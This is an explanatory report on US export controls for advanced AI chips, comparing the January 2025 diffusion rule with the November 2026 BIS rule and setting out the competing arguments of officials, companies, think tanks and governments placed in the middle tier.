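
### The November 2026 rule: licenses for five more countries

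BIS finally issued the replacement in mid-November 2026, amid reports that some of the Nvidia chips in $12 billion of deals with the Chinese company Megaspeed may have gone to China, as Johnson (2026) noted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It took effect on publication, on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. That is an odd arrangement for an export control, which BIS would normally write itself. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

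The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose the five because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need these licenses, but their suppliers must report the shipments. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) gives December 1, 2026 as the start of monthly reporting. Microsoft, for example, can put chips in its own data center in Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian, Japanese or German company there needs one. Under the January 2025 rule, large Japanese and German companies could have qualified for the same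 worldwide approval as Microsoft.

BIS also restored the older license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster explains. Sellers had kept applying for these licenses, so the change made little practical difference to buyers in Vietnam or Saudi Arabia. The exclusion for American companies covers only the five newly named countries, so an American hyperscaler can need a license for Vietnam but not for Thailand.

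Being on a list of controlled destinations also affects chip designers. BIS already required factories that make or package advanced chips for unapproved designers to presume that the chips were controlled AI chips for data centers. There were several ways to overcome that presumption, and the November 2026 rule removes some of them for designers in countries that need a license. For example, a start-up in Singapore that designs an advanced chip for cars could find it harder to get the chip made in Taiwan, even if it never buys an Nvidia processor.

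### Data centers with Chinese customers

Chinese companies had been able to rent chips in foreign data centers because BIS had concluded in a 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new rule narrows that position but does not entirely overturn it.

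BIS now requires a license from anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies based in China, another embargoed country or Macau. The rule applies in every foreign country, including close allies, and officials review applications case by case. It covers the movement of chips abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

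Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one service across several buildings. An operator that waits until the chips have arrived to sign up Chinese customers may still need a license, because a change of use can require one. Sellers also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content.

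The threshold blocks frontier training much more effectively than it blocks the use of finished models. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 760 H100s more than a decade, but the same chips could run 30 copies of a model with a trillion weights. A Chinese company could apparently rent that many chips at each of several unconnected data centers, and it would lose little by splitting up the copies because they don't need to communicate.

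BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because it did not think they posed the same threat. The exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model. An operator therefore has to know what its customer is doing with the chips as well as who owns the customer.

Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue, or they will "face future export restrictions". Gayed calculates that the period ends on February 17, 2027. Operators must have received the license by then, so meeting the deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS processes applications.

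Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of such existing services "contestable". Operators can point out that BIS had told the industry for years that remote access was not an export. The firm also expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects for public comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027. The rule already applies, but BIS could still change these details.

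### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The November 2026 rule removed most of the January 2025 rule from the regulations. Gayed's list of deletions includes the exceptions for companies from Tier 1 and for small orders, the control on model weights, and the framework for approving data center operators as validated end users. BIS kept the exception for private companies that make or assemble chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

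The new rule is stricter than BIS's actual treatment of exports since May 2025. Gayed, who writes for investors, calls the result one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, which is fair if the comparison is with the text of the January 2025 rule. But an independent Malaysian company that could buy 10,000 H100s without a license on November 18 needed one a day later. It even lost the allowance of 1,700 H100s a year that the January 2025 rule would have given it.

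### The two rules compared

| | January 2025 rule (never enforced) | November 2026 rule (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| What sorts countries | A list of trusted countries, a list of arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and a middle group of all the rest | The older country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus five countries named for diversion risk; Commerce can add more |
| What is capped | Licensed chips per Tier 2 country (about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027); chips per national validated end user; the share of its computing power that a universal validated end user could place abroad | No national or company quota on chips; a license is needed where a data center supplies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power to companies from embargoed countries or Macau |
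| Who is favored | Companies headquartered in any Tier 1 country | In the five named countries, companies headquartered in the United States |
| What is asked of operators | From validated end users: security standards, customer lists, regular reports and proof of where the chips are | Checks on who owns their customers, and a license for large-scale service to companies from embargoed countries or Macau |
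| What is asked of foreign governments | Assurances, in exchange for a doubled cap or to support a company's approval | Action against evasion, under threat of import restrictions and stricter export controls |
| Model weights | License for closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more | No control |

Tiers have returned in the sense that a buyer's access to chips again depends on its location and where its parent company is headquartered. Countries now fall into roughly four groups. In most, an ordinary buyer needs no license. In the five named countries, everyone but American companies needs one. In the D:1 and D:4 countries without favored status, American companies need one too. In the embargoed countries and Macau, BIS generally presumes it will deny a license, but it now allows case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips in China.

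The quotas have not returned, and most countries in the old middle tier now face fewer restrictions. The January 2025 rule limited chip exports to every country except those the United States listed as trusted. The November 2026 rule restricts only the countries that the United States lists as concerns, so Poland, Portugal, India and Switzerland are now treated the same as Germany. Their position is less secure than Germany's was under the earlier rule, however, because the Commerce Department can move a country to the restricted list without negotiating a cap or offering it a way to earn a higher one.

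The Polish company that wanted 60,000 H100s in Poland no longer needs a license, and neither does its American competitor. If both projects were in Malaysia, the American company would still not need a license, but a Malaysian rival would have to apply for one. No quota would limit the rival's purchases, but it would not have a fixed allowance either.

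## The case for keeping advanced computing with allies

Supporters of the January 2025 rule wanted developers to train the most powerful models in the United States and a small group of allied countries, a broader aim than that of the older controls, which tried to keep chips out of China. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would achieve this aim while spreading American AI around the world. The case for the rule rests on a forecast of what future models will be able to do and a judgment about how long the United States can control who builds them.

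### The danger and the means of control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its account of the danger on two government assessments from 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had concluded that AI could improve military and intelligence systems, support powerful cyberattacks, assist mass surveillance and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The Department of Homeland Security had reached a similar conclusion about weapons. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could give an amateur protocols and troubleshooting help. It expected these dangers to grow as models improved.

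A government that wants to limit who can build such models needs an ingredient it can control. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that computing power is the best candidate. Chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, which makes them easier to control than algorithms and know-how, which spread through conversations between researchers and through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output.

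In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a RAND paper, Lennart Heim explains that the rule used computing power as a "leverage point" to pursue three aims that seem to conflict: keeping the lead in AI, managing security risks and letting other countries benefit. Heim also notes that the rule gave computing providers from Tier 1 a leading role. If an American hyperscaler builds a data center in Poland, for example, Polish firms get computing power nearby, while a company that the US government can regulate keeps control of the chips.

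A week after BIS announced the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched a model OpenAI had released about four months earlier. DeepSeek had used much less computing power than the makers of comparable Western models. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says American policy swung within that week from extreme confidence to "creeping self-doubt". If a Chinese company could build such a model with so few chips, limits on chips might not achieve much.

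Egan replies that followers always have an easier time than leaders. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months, but advancing the frontier takes more and more of it. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

If the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability halves every eight months, a training run that requires 32,000 H100s for three months would need only 4,000 two years later. Limits on chips can therefore delay other countries, but can't keep a particular capability from them permanently. Supporters think the delay is worthwhile because the leading country will have more capable models by then, and more chips for experiments and for running its models.

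Those who favor keeping advanced computing with allies doubt that American control over the chip supply will last. Egan warns that the American lead may be short-lived, since China is putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through one state fund, an electricity shortage is slowing data center construction in the United States, and even some close allies want computing power that doesn't depend on American companies. Supporters of the caps concluded that Washington should set its terms while buyers had few alternatives. Egan, writing after BIS dropped the rule, wanted to keep frontier training with the closest allies but promote exports below that level much more actively.

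### Protecting the largest clusters

The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, set out the security argument in December 2024, a month before the rule. It drew on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics. A government that hosts a data center has physical access to it, which makes it easier to steal model weights, training data and research ideas. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and such an operation would be easier inside Saudi Arabia. A host government could also seize a data center if it thought a breakthrough was near, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Chinese spies would also find the Gulf states easier to work in than the United States or its closest allies.

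This argument is stronger the sooner AI becomes that valuable. Carnegie traces its clearest statement to a June 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought breakthroughs that change the balance of power could come within a few years. If he is right, even a short delay for rivals could matter a great deal. Someone who expects AI to transform economies over decades has less reason to offend friendly governments to delay rivals by a year or two.

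Some supporters also worried about accidents. Carnegie describes their fear that a race between the United States and China already gives both sides reasons to cut corners on safety, and that a third or fourth competitor would leave everyone less time for testing. On this view, the number of countries that can train frontier models matters even if all of them are friendly.

The rule only partly followed the security argument. Running a model in a country means storing its weights there, and the rule let Tier 1 companies store weights in secured facilities throughout Tier 2. BIS accepted some risk of theft to spread American AI and relied on its security standards to reduce that risk.

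### Access in return for security

BIS offered governments and companies in other countries both advanced models and the large clusters needed to train them if they accepted its security measures. Such a bargain is easier to enforce when the benefits arrive in stages. The limit for a national validated end user was to grow eightfold by 2027, so one that broke its promises in the first year would have risked losing a much larger allowance later.

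CNAS endorsed these security aims, but not every detail of the rule, in its April 2025 comments, *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion*. It thought the rule's complexity had alarmed partners, and it urged BIS to write only rules it could enforce. It proposed keeping something like the caps for countries able to overtake the United States in AI, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and letting small quantities of chips move easily everywhere else. It also warned that keeping chips in allied data centers offers little protection if an adversary can rent them. It wanted BIS to keep the control on model weights or, failing that, to make operators check the identity of customers who use frontier-scale computing power.

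The AI company Anthropic publicly supported the rule in April 2025. It asked BIS to lower the limit on small orders, which it thought smugglers could exploit, and to let Tier 2 countries with secure data centers obtain more chips through agreements between governments.

### One worldwide rule

Supporters of a worldwide rule worried that if BIS pursued the same aims by adding only a few countries to its existing license requirements, chips would be diverted through other countries. If exports to Malaysia need a license but exports to Thailand do not, a smuggler can set up a company in Thailand. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that every new overseas data center adds a possible route for diversion, and that cloud companies choose sites for cheap power and financial incentives rather than for American security. CNAS added that even a short pause in the controls could lead to a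 rush of stockpiling and smuggling.

A published rule also lets buyers know in advance how much they can buy. Under US export control law, rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and BIS cited that phrase when it gave companies four months to prepare. The rule was only partly predictable, since national validated end users could face extra conditions, but a company in Brazil could have checked its country's remaining allotment before planning a data center.

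Fixed amounts also leave less room for bargaining. When licenses depend on negotiation, a government with money to invest can ask for far more than its neighbors get. According to Egan, the agreement the Trump administration announced with the Emirates in May 2025 would allow imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even if each chip counts as only one H100, a single year's imports would be ten times what the ordinary cap allowed over three years.

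Supporters expected the caps to have little effect on most countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States and that American companies dominated the cloud market, so parts of the rule "may appear more dramatic at first glance than they truly are". The 1,700 H100s a year that a Tier 2 buyer could import without a license were enough to run 68 copies of a model with a trillion weights, at 25 chips each. The cap of 50,000 H100s would have filled data centers drawing about 70 megawatts. Customers could also keep using American models over the internet without limit.

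No country ever reached its cap, so this reasoning relies on arithmetic and on the market in early 2025. It also implies that the caps were meant for the few countries planning very large clusters, and that the other Tier 2 countries were included mainly to keep chips from being diverted through them.

### American buyers first

Some members of Congress and advocacy groups wanted stricter limits than the rule or the deals that followed it. One proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chip companies serve American customers first. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2025 that the bill's original version covered sales to allies as well as rivals. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that advanced chips were so scarce that each one sold abroad was one the United States could not use. That argument applies to sales to Germany as much as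 to China, but restricting sales to allies conflicts with the idea of a trusted group of countries that share advanced computing.

The Senate passed a narrower version in October 2025 as part of its annual defense bill. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that sellers would have had to fill outstanding American orders first and could not have offered better prices abroad. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the priority applied to sales to "countries of concern", such as China. With that limit, the act would have done little to restrict sales to Poland or India.

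According to the law firm Baker Botts, the House bill had no such provision because House leaders had blocked a vote on it. Nvidia then lobbied against the act with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final defense bill (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

As of December 2026, the GAIN AI Act is still not law. Its sponsor's office claims that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China includes the bill's main principles (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Banks has since turned to the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

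### Chips that can prove where they are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, deals with chips after they have left the United States. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a security mechanism for covered chips sent to any foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether a chip had been diverted, as far as was practicable with the technology available at enactment.

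Commerce could choose among several methods, including audits at the buyer's site and "ping" checks of the chip's location. In a ping check, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. If a chip sold to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur replies that quickly to a server in Singapore, it cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, since network congestion may be the cause.

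The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately said the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. On November 30, 2026, however, it announced that it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, Faisal reports.

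Rehman, who wants the act to be tougher, objects that it requires only "periodic" audits. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move equipment before they arrive. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, responds to the opposite worry by claiming that the act forbids remote "kill switches". The clause it quotes only bars interpreting the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip's operation.

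The act has no tiers, so chips in Germany and Malaysia alike would need a security mechanism. The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports without increasing smuggling, which would make broad limits on countries less necessary. But the checks would not address every danger that led BIS to propose tiers, because a Chinese company could still rent a chip that stays in its approved location, and the host government could still copy the model weights stored with it.

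By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passage. The House committee had approved it 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act*. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the 2027 defense bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists the act among three chip bills in the House text. The defense bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on December 9 and then to final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

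### Claims the case depends on

The supporters disagree about details, but the case for tiers depends on several factual claims:

- Within a few years, frontier models will give whoever holds them important military, cyber or weapons capabilities, and a short lead will matter.
- Training those models will continue to require very large clusters of chips that the United States and its partners control.
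- Without limits, companies would build a significant share of those clusters outside the closest allies.
- Operators can protect weights better in Tier 1 countries than in places such as the Gulf.
- Foreign operators and governments want American chips enough to accept security conditions, and BIS can check that they comply.
- Most countries in Tier 2 need few enough chips that the caps would cost them little.
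- China cannot supply enough comparable chips to the countries that the United States restricts, at least while the limits last.

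## The case for selling American chips widely

Opponents of the January 2025 rule mostly argued that restricted countries could buy chips elsewhere. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, wrote in a company essay, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), that country quotas made sense only if no foreign supplier existed. He wanted American companies to "flood the zone" by selling chips and cloud services everywhere before Chinese rivals could. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, a trade association for makers of chip manufacturing equipment, wrote to President Biden to complain, according to Virtualization Review (2025).

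### From sales to influence

The argument starts with software developers, who write programs for the chips they have. Most AI developers have Nvidia's, so code and skills accumulate around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Anyone who switches to another company's chips has to rewrite or retune some of that code. In May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described to the Senate a similar "flywheel" in which computing power attracts models, models attract applications, and customers for the applications pay for more computing power (Smith 2025, *Winning the AI Race*). He therefore expected the "fastest first mover" to win other countries' business.

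Sales also pay for the next generation of chips. Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States in early 2025, and designing a chip costs about the same however many the company sells. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, made the same point about data centers. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on them that year, more than half of it in the United States, and said that sustaining that level of investment depended partly on selling services abroad.

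The next step in the argument is that a country refused American chips would buy Chinese ones. Glueck expected such a country to make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. That works better for running models than for training them, and either way the buyer needs more electricity. China would also need chips to spare. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) criticized much of the rule but said it was incorrect to think that Huawei and China could use the rule to gain influence abroad.

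China might gain influence even without exporting chips. Under the January 2025 rule, a developer in a Tier 2 country could escape US control over a powerful model's weights by publishing them. CSIS warned that this would push Tier 2 countries toward open models, where China is the largest contributor.

Smith's main evidence for the last step, that market share brings influence, is the history of telecommunications. American and European companies set the early standards, but Huawei, helped by Chinese government subsidies, came to supply the backbone of many countries' networks. By 2020 the first Trump administration was struggling with the security implications. This history suggests that a subsidized Chinese supplier can displace established Western ones. But Western governments had not capped their own companies' sales of network equipment, so it is weak evidence of what a cap would do.

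A supplier has leverage because it can stop deliveries. This conflicts somewhat with what Smith wanted, which was for Washington to assure customers of "sustained and uninterrupted access". Each time Washington uses chips to extract concessions, it gives its customers more reason to look for another supplier.

The second Trump administration adopted most of this argument. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American chips, models and software together to any country willing to join an American alliance on AI, and warned that allies would otherwise turn to rivals.

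### Limits on friendly countries

Some opponents objected to any limit on chip sales to friendly countries. In January 2025, Nvidia argued that Washington had for decades wisely let companies design and sell mainstream computers as they chose, and accused the Biden administration of trying to "rig market outcomes". It also claimed that the rule would do nothing for security because it covered technology already found in gaming PCs. That claim was weak, since the rule let chips not meant for data centers go to Tier 2 countries without a license.

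Oracle accepted some controls. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) agreed that the United States must control the use of AI chips abroad to develop weapons of mass destruction and to train frontier models that could lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Glueck suggested rules for those uses and for the largest data centers, which use too much power to be hidden. Most other chips in commercial clouds serve customers such as banks and hospitals, and the cloud company that owns the chips knows where they are.

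Supporters of the rule also wanted to control the largest clusters and leave ordinary business alone, but they disagreed with critics about whether this required limiting the quantity of chips each country could get. A rule about uses depends on data center operators to notice and report forbidden uses. A limit on quantity works even if an operator is careless or dishonest, but once a country reaches it, hospitals and banks there can't get more chips either.

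Patel and colleagues calculated that a single cluster of about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, costing roughly $1 billion, would have used up a country's entire cap. That cap is small for a large economy such as India. But Glueck greatly overstated the rule's effect in claiming that it would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80% and hand it to China. Nearly 80% of countries were in Tier 2, but Patel and colleagues found that Tier 1 had most of the world's existing and planned AI data center capacity outside China. They thought total chip shipments might not fall much, because companies would build more in Tier 1 or leave overseas projects to American hyperscalers.

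### Complexity

Even people who accept limits on friendly countries could think this rule unworkable. Patel and colleagues counted 19 certification and policy requirements for validated end users, and four government departments had to approve each application. Glueck listed practical questions that the draft left open, such as whether replacing old chips would count toward a country's cap and how the rule would apply to a bank that keeps a cloud company's equipment in its own building.

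The security standard for universal approval was another problem. Companies had to meet FedRAMP High, a set of requirements that the US government wrote for cloud companies handling its sensitive data. Glueck (2025) pointed out in *America Last?* that one of these requirements is that data centers be in US territory or under US jurisdiction, so no data center abroad complied. BIS would presumably have had to waive or adapt that requirement, since it created universal approval so that companies could build abroad.

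Glueck also objected to the ratios. Because each limit was a share of a company's worldwide computing power, a company that added chips in Texas to run business software could then place more in India. Glueck argued that whether a given number of chips in India is dangerous does not depend on how many the company owns in Texas. The objection is fair if the danger comes from the size of a particular cluster. But the ratios were also meant to keep most of each company's computing power in Tier 1, which a fixed limit on the number of chips could not ensure.

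Some supporters of tiers conceded several of these points. In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) recommended dropping the 7% limit because they thought it added little security beyond the other safeguards. They also wanted to add Israel, Switzerland, Poland and the other excluded EU members to the favored group. These changes would have simplified the rule while keeping its tiers.

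They doubted that the alternatives would be simpler to run. The Biden administration took months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government. They expected separate negotiations with dozens of countries to produce either a backlog of license applications or bad deals.

### Whether the rule favored the largest cloud companies

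Patel and colleagues called the rule "regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". Their data showed that all the major American hyperscalers would keep well over half their computing power in the United States for the next few years, and comfortably more than 75% in Tier 1. The ratios would therefore have done little to constrain most of them, while local competitors in Tier 2 countries faced caps or a harder approval process. American companies would not have benefited equally, since Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia would have brought it to the 7% limit and Oracle was "way over the limitations".

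Oracle thus had a commercial reason to attack the ratios. Glueck calculated that a company could fill only about three and a half Tier 2 countries to the 7% limit before reaching the 25% limit for all of Tier 2, and concluded that most countries would get nothing from American companies with universal approval. But a company with a million H100 equivalents could have spread its chips more thinly, putting 10,000 in each of 25 countries.

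The evidence for favoritism is about the rule's effects. "Capture" usually means that companies shaped a rule for their own benefit, but Microsoft lobbied against this one. Glueck wrote that the rule's supporters in government claimed to be protecting American hyperscalers from foreign competition, and that Oracle did not want the help. Officials may simply have preferred large American companies because they were easier to regulate than hundreds of foreign ones.

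### Security conditions without caps

Microsoft took a position between Oracle and the rule's supporters. It wanted to keep the security standards for data centers, the safeguards against diversion and the restrictions on adversaries' use of AI services, and it asked for more money for the Commerce Department to enforce them. But it wanted the government to abolish the quantity limits and stop placing friendly countries in a second tier.

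Customers choosing a cloud company want to know that they can buy more computing power from it in five years. Microsoft's main argument was that the controls had made customers in Tier 2 countries begin to doubt this. Smith had just been in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's Polish data centers, which included buying electrical generators made in Indiana. Polish leaders wondered why the US government was urging Europe to buy more American goods while making Poland's access to American chips uncertain.

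The proposal also suited Microsoft commercially. Microsoft builds AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, so it can spread the cost of audits and security staff over far more chips than a small local competitor can. Strict standards without caps would therefore probably have strengthened its position.

Security conditions would address theft and smuggling but would not limit how much computing power ended up outside the closest allies. A government could still seize a very large, well-guarded cluster in its country. Whether Microsoft's compromise is good enough therefore depends on how likely such a seizure is and how much it matters where companies train frontier models.

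### Scarcity, leverage and smuggling

Supporters of limits reply that chips are scarce, so an American company can't use a chip that is sold abroad. If so, the limits would not have reduced the money available for designing new chips, because Nvidia could have sold the same chips at home. But scarcity changes over time. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues reported that H100 prices were falling fast, and doubted that Western demand would make up for lost sales to China. Electricity can also be scarcer than chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, arguing against restrictions on close allies, noted that American companies need power in places such as Canada, Australia and Norway to build as fast as they plan.

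The Trump administration itself accepted the scarcity argument in China's case. When BIS eased its policy on H200 sales there in January 2026, it required exporters to show that the sales would not reduce the supply for American customers, and limited the volume to half of what they shipped within the United States.

A second reply is that Washington can sell chips and attach conditions. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the United States should, for example, require the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and chip companies as a condition of getting American chips. If it removed every restriction outside the embargoed countries, it would give up that leverage and get nothing in return. Critics answer that the conditions can drive buyers away. The law firm Steptoe reports that most critics thought the rule would push undecided countries toward other partners.

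Supporters also argue that dependence on American chips does nothing to stop diversion. A reseller in Malaysia may depend entirely on Nvidia and still sell to a Chinese buyer who pays more. AIAIAI.FYI reported in December 2026 that, according to SemiAnalysis, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is equivalent to about a million H100s.

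David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, played down this risk in June 2025. He said that AI chips come in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so inspectors could easily check that they were still in place. Counting racks can help catch smuggling, but it doesn't reveal whether a Chinese company is renting the chips remotely. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access.

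### From the withdrawal to the November 2026 rule

In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS gave reasons for dropping the rule that only partly match the industry's complaints. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing technology with trusted countries. BIS did not argue in the announcement that those countries would otherwise buy from China. On the same day, it tried to make Chinese chips less attractive by warning that using Huawei's chips could violate US law.

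The November 2026 rule departs from this approach most clearly by adding license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Microsoft had named Singapore and Indonesia among the friends harmed by Tier 2 status, and Glueck had complained that Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil were left out of the favored group. The administration had objected to calling countries second-tier, but it now publicly calls these five a diversion risk. It also put the rule into effect on the day of publication. Glueck had attacked the Biden administration for rushing, though it gave companies four months to comply.

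Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted something like this in May 2025. They noted that smuggling had spread to Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls on the Gulf and Central Asia, and expected new controls on Southeast Asia to push it to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. The 2026 list already includes one Latin American country.

Nvidia argued that restricting chip sales would weaken American leadership in AI. It opposed the tiered controls when the Biden administration announced them in January 2025. That May, chief executive Jensen Huang called US export controls on China a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% over four years, and that the controls had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

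The administration kept part of this argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security still says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, and buyers in most countries face no quota. But in the five named countries, the rule favors American cloud services over direct chip sales. A Malaysian company can rent Nvidia chips from Microsoft without a license, but needs one to buy its own. Local developers would still learn to use Nvidia's hardware, as advocates of wide sales hope, but an American company would own it.

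AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. Some of that business probably served the Chinese customers the administration meant to cut off, so the figure likely overstates the cost to other buyers.

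## The objections of countries placed in the middle

Governments in Tier 2 opposed the January 2025 rule for different reasons than American chip and cloud companies, which worried about sales. Ministers in Warsaw, Brussels and Singapore asked why Washington trusted their countries less than others, and what they could do about it. The evidence for their case comes mostly from official statements, which governments write partly with negotiations in mind. In February 2025 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, declined to tell parliament whether the rule's cap on chips would constrain the country, because the answer could weaken its negotiating position, according to the *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025) from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry.

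### Unequal treatment among friends

The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, its commissioners for technology and trade argued that the United States would gain if the whole European Union could buy AI chips without limits. They called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

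The EU's single market is supposed to let companies from any member state do business in all the others on equal terms. Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule divided this market into tiers and endangered the EU's common approach to AI, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Czech and German companies, for example, could not have used the Tier 1 exception in each other's countries. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also warned of "artificial divisions" in the market.

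Within the EU, the line between the first and second tiers largely separated older members from newer ones. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (Wójtowicz and Zaręba, 2025), a paper for a Polish foreign policy institute, points out that the second tier included all 13 countries admitted since 2004. Four of the 14 older members (Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal) were also in the second tier.

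Many of the newer EU members also belong to NATO, which made the ranking harder to accept. PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025) reports that Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said Washington did not understand that it had "a loyal ally". He also said the US had not told Poland about the decision beforehand. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the unequal treatment of both EU members and NATO allies.

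India, Israel and Switzerland could not appeal to EU or NATO membership, but all three were already in BIS's favored country groups. The new rule put them in the same tier as Yemen, as Barath Harithas noted in an analysis for CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The Europeans objected to the tier in which 17 countries were placed, so the United States could have satisfied them by moving those countries up a tier, but this would not have helped India or Singapore.

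### No stated way into Tier 1

Singapore's government said the US had not told it of any improvements required for reclassification. It was answering a question from Jamus Lim, a member of parliament, according to the *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025) from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry.

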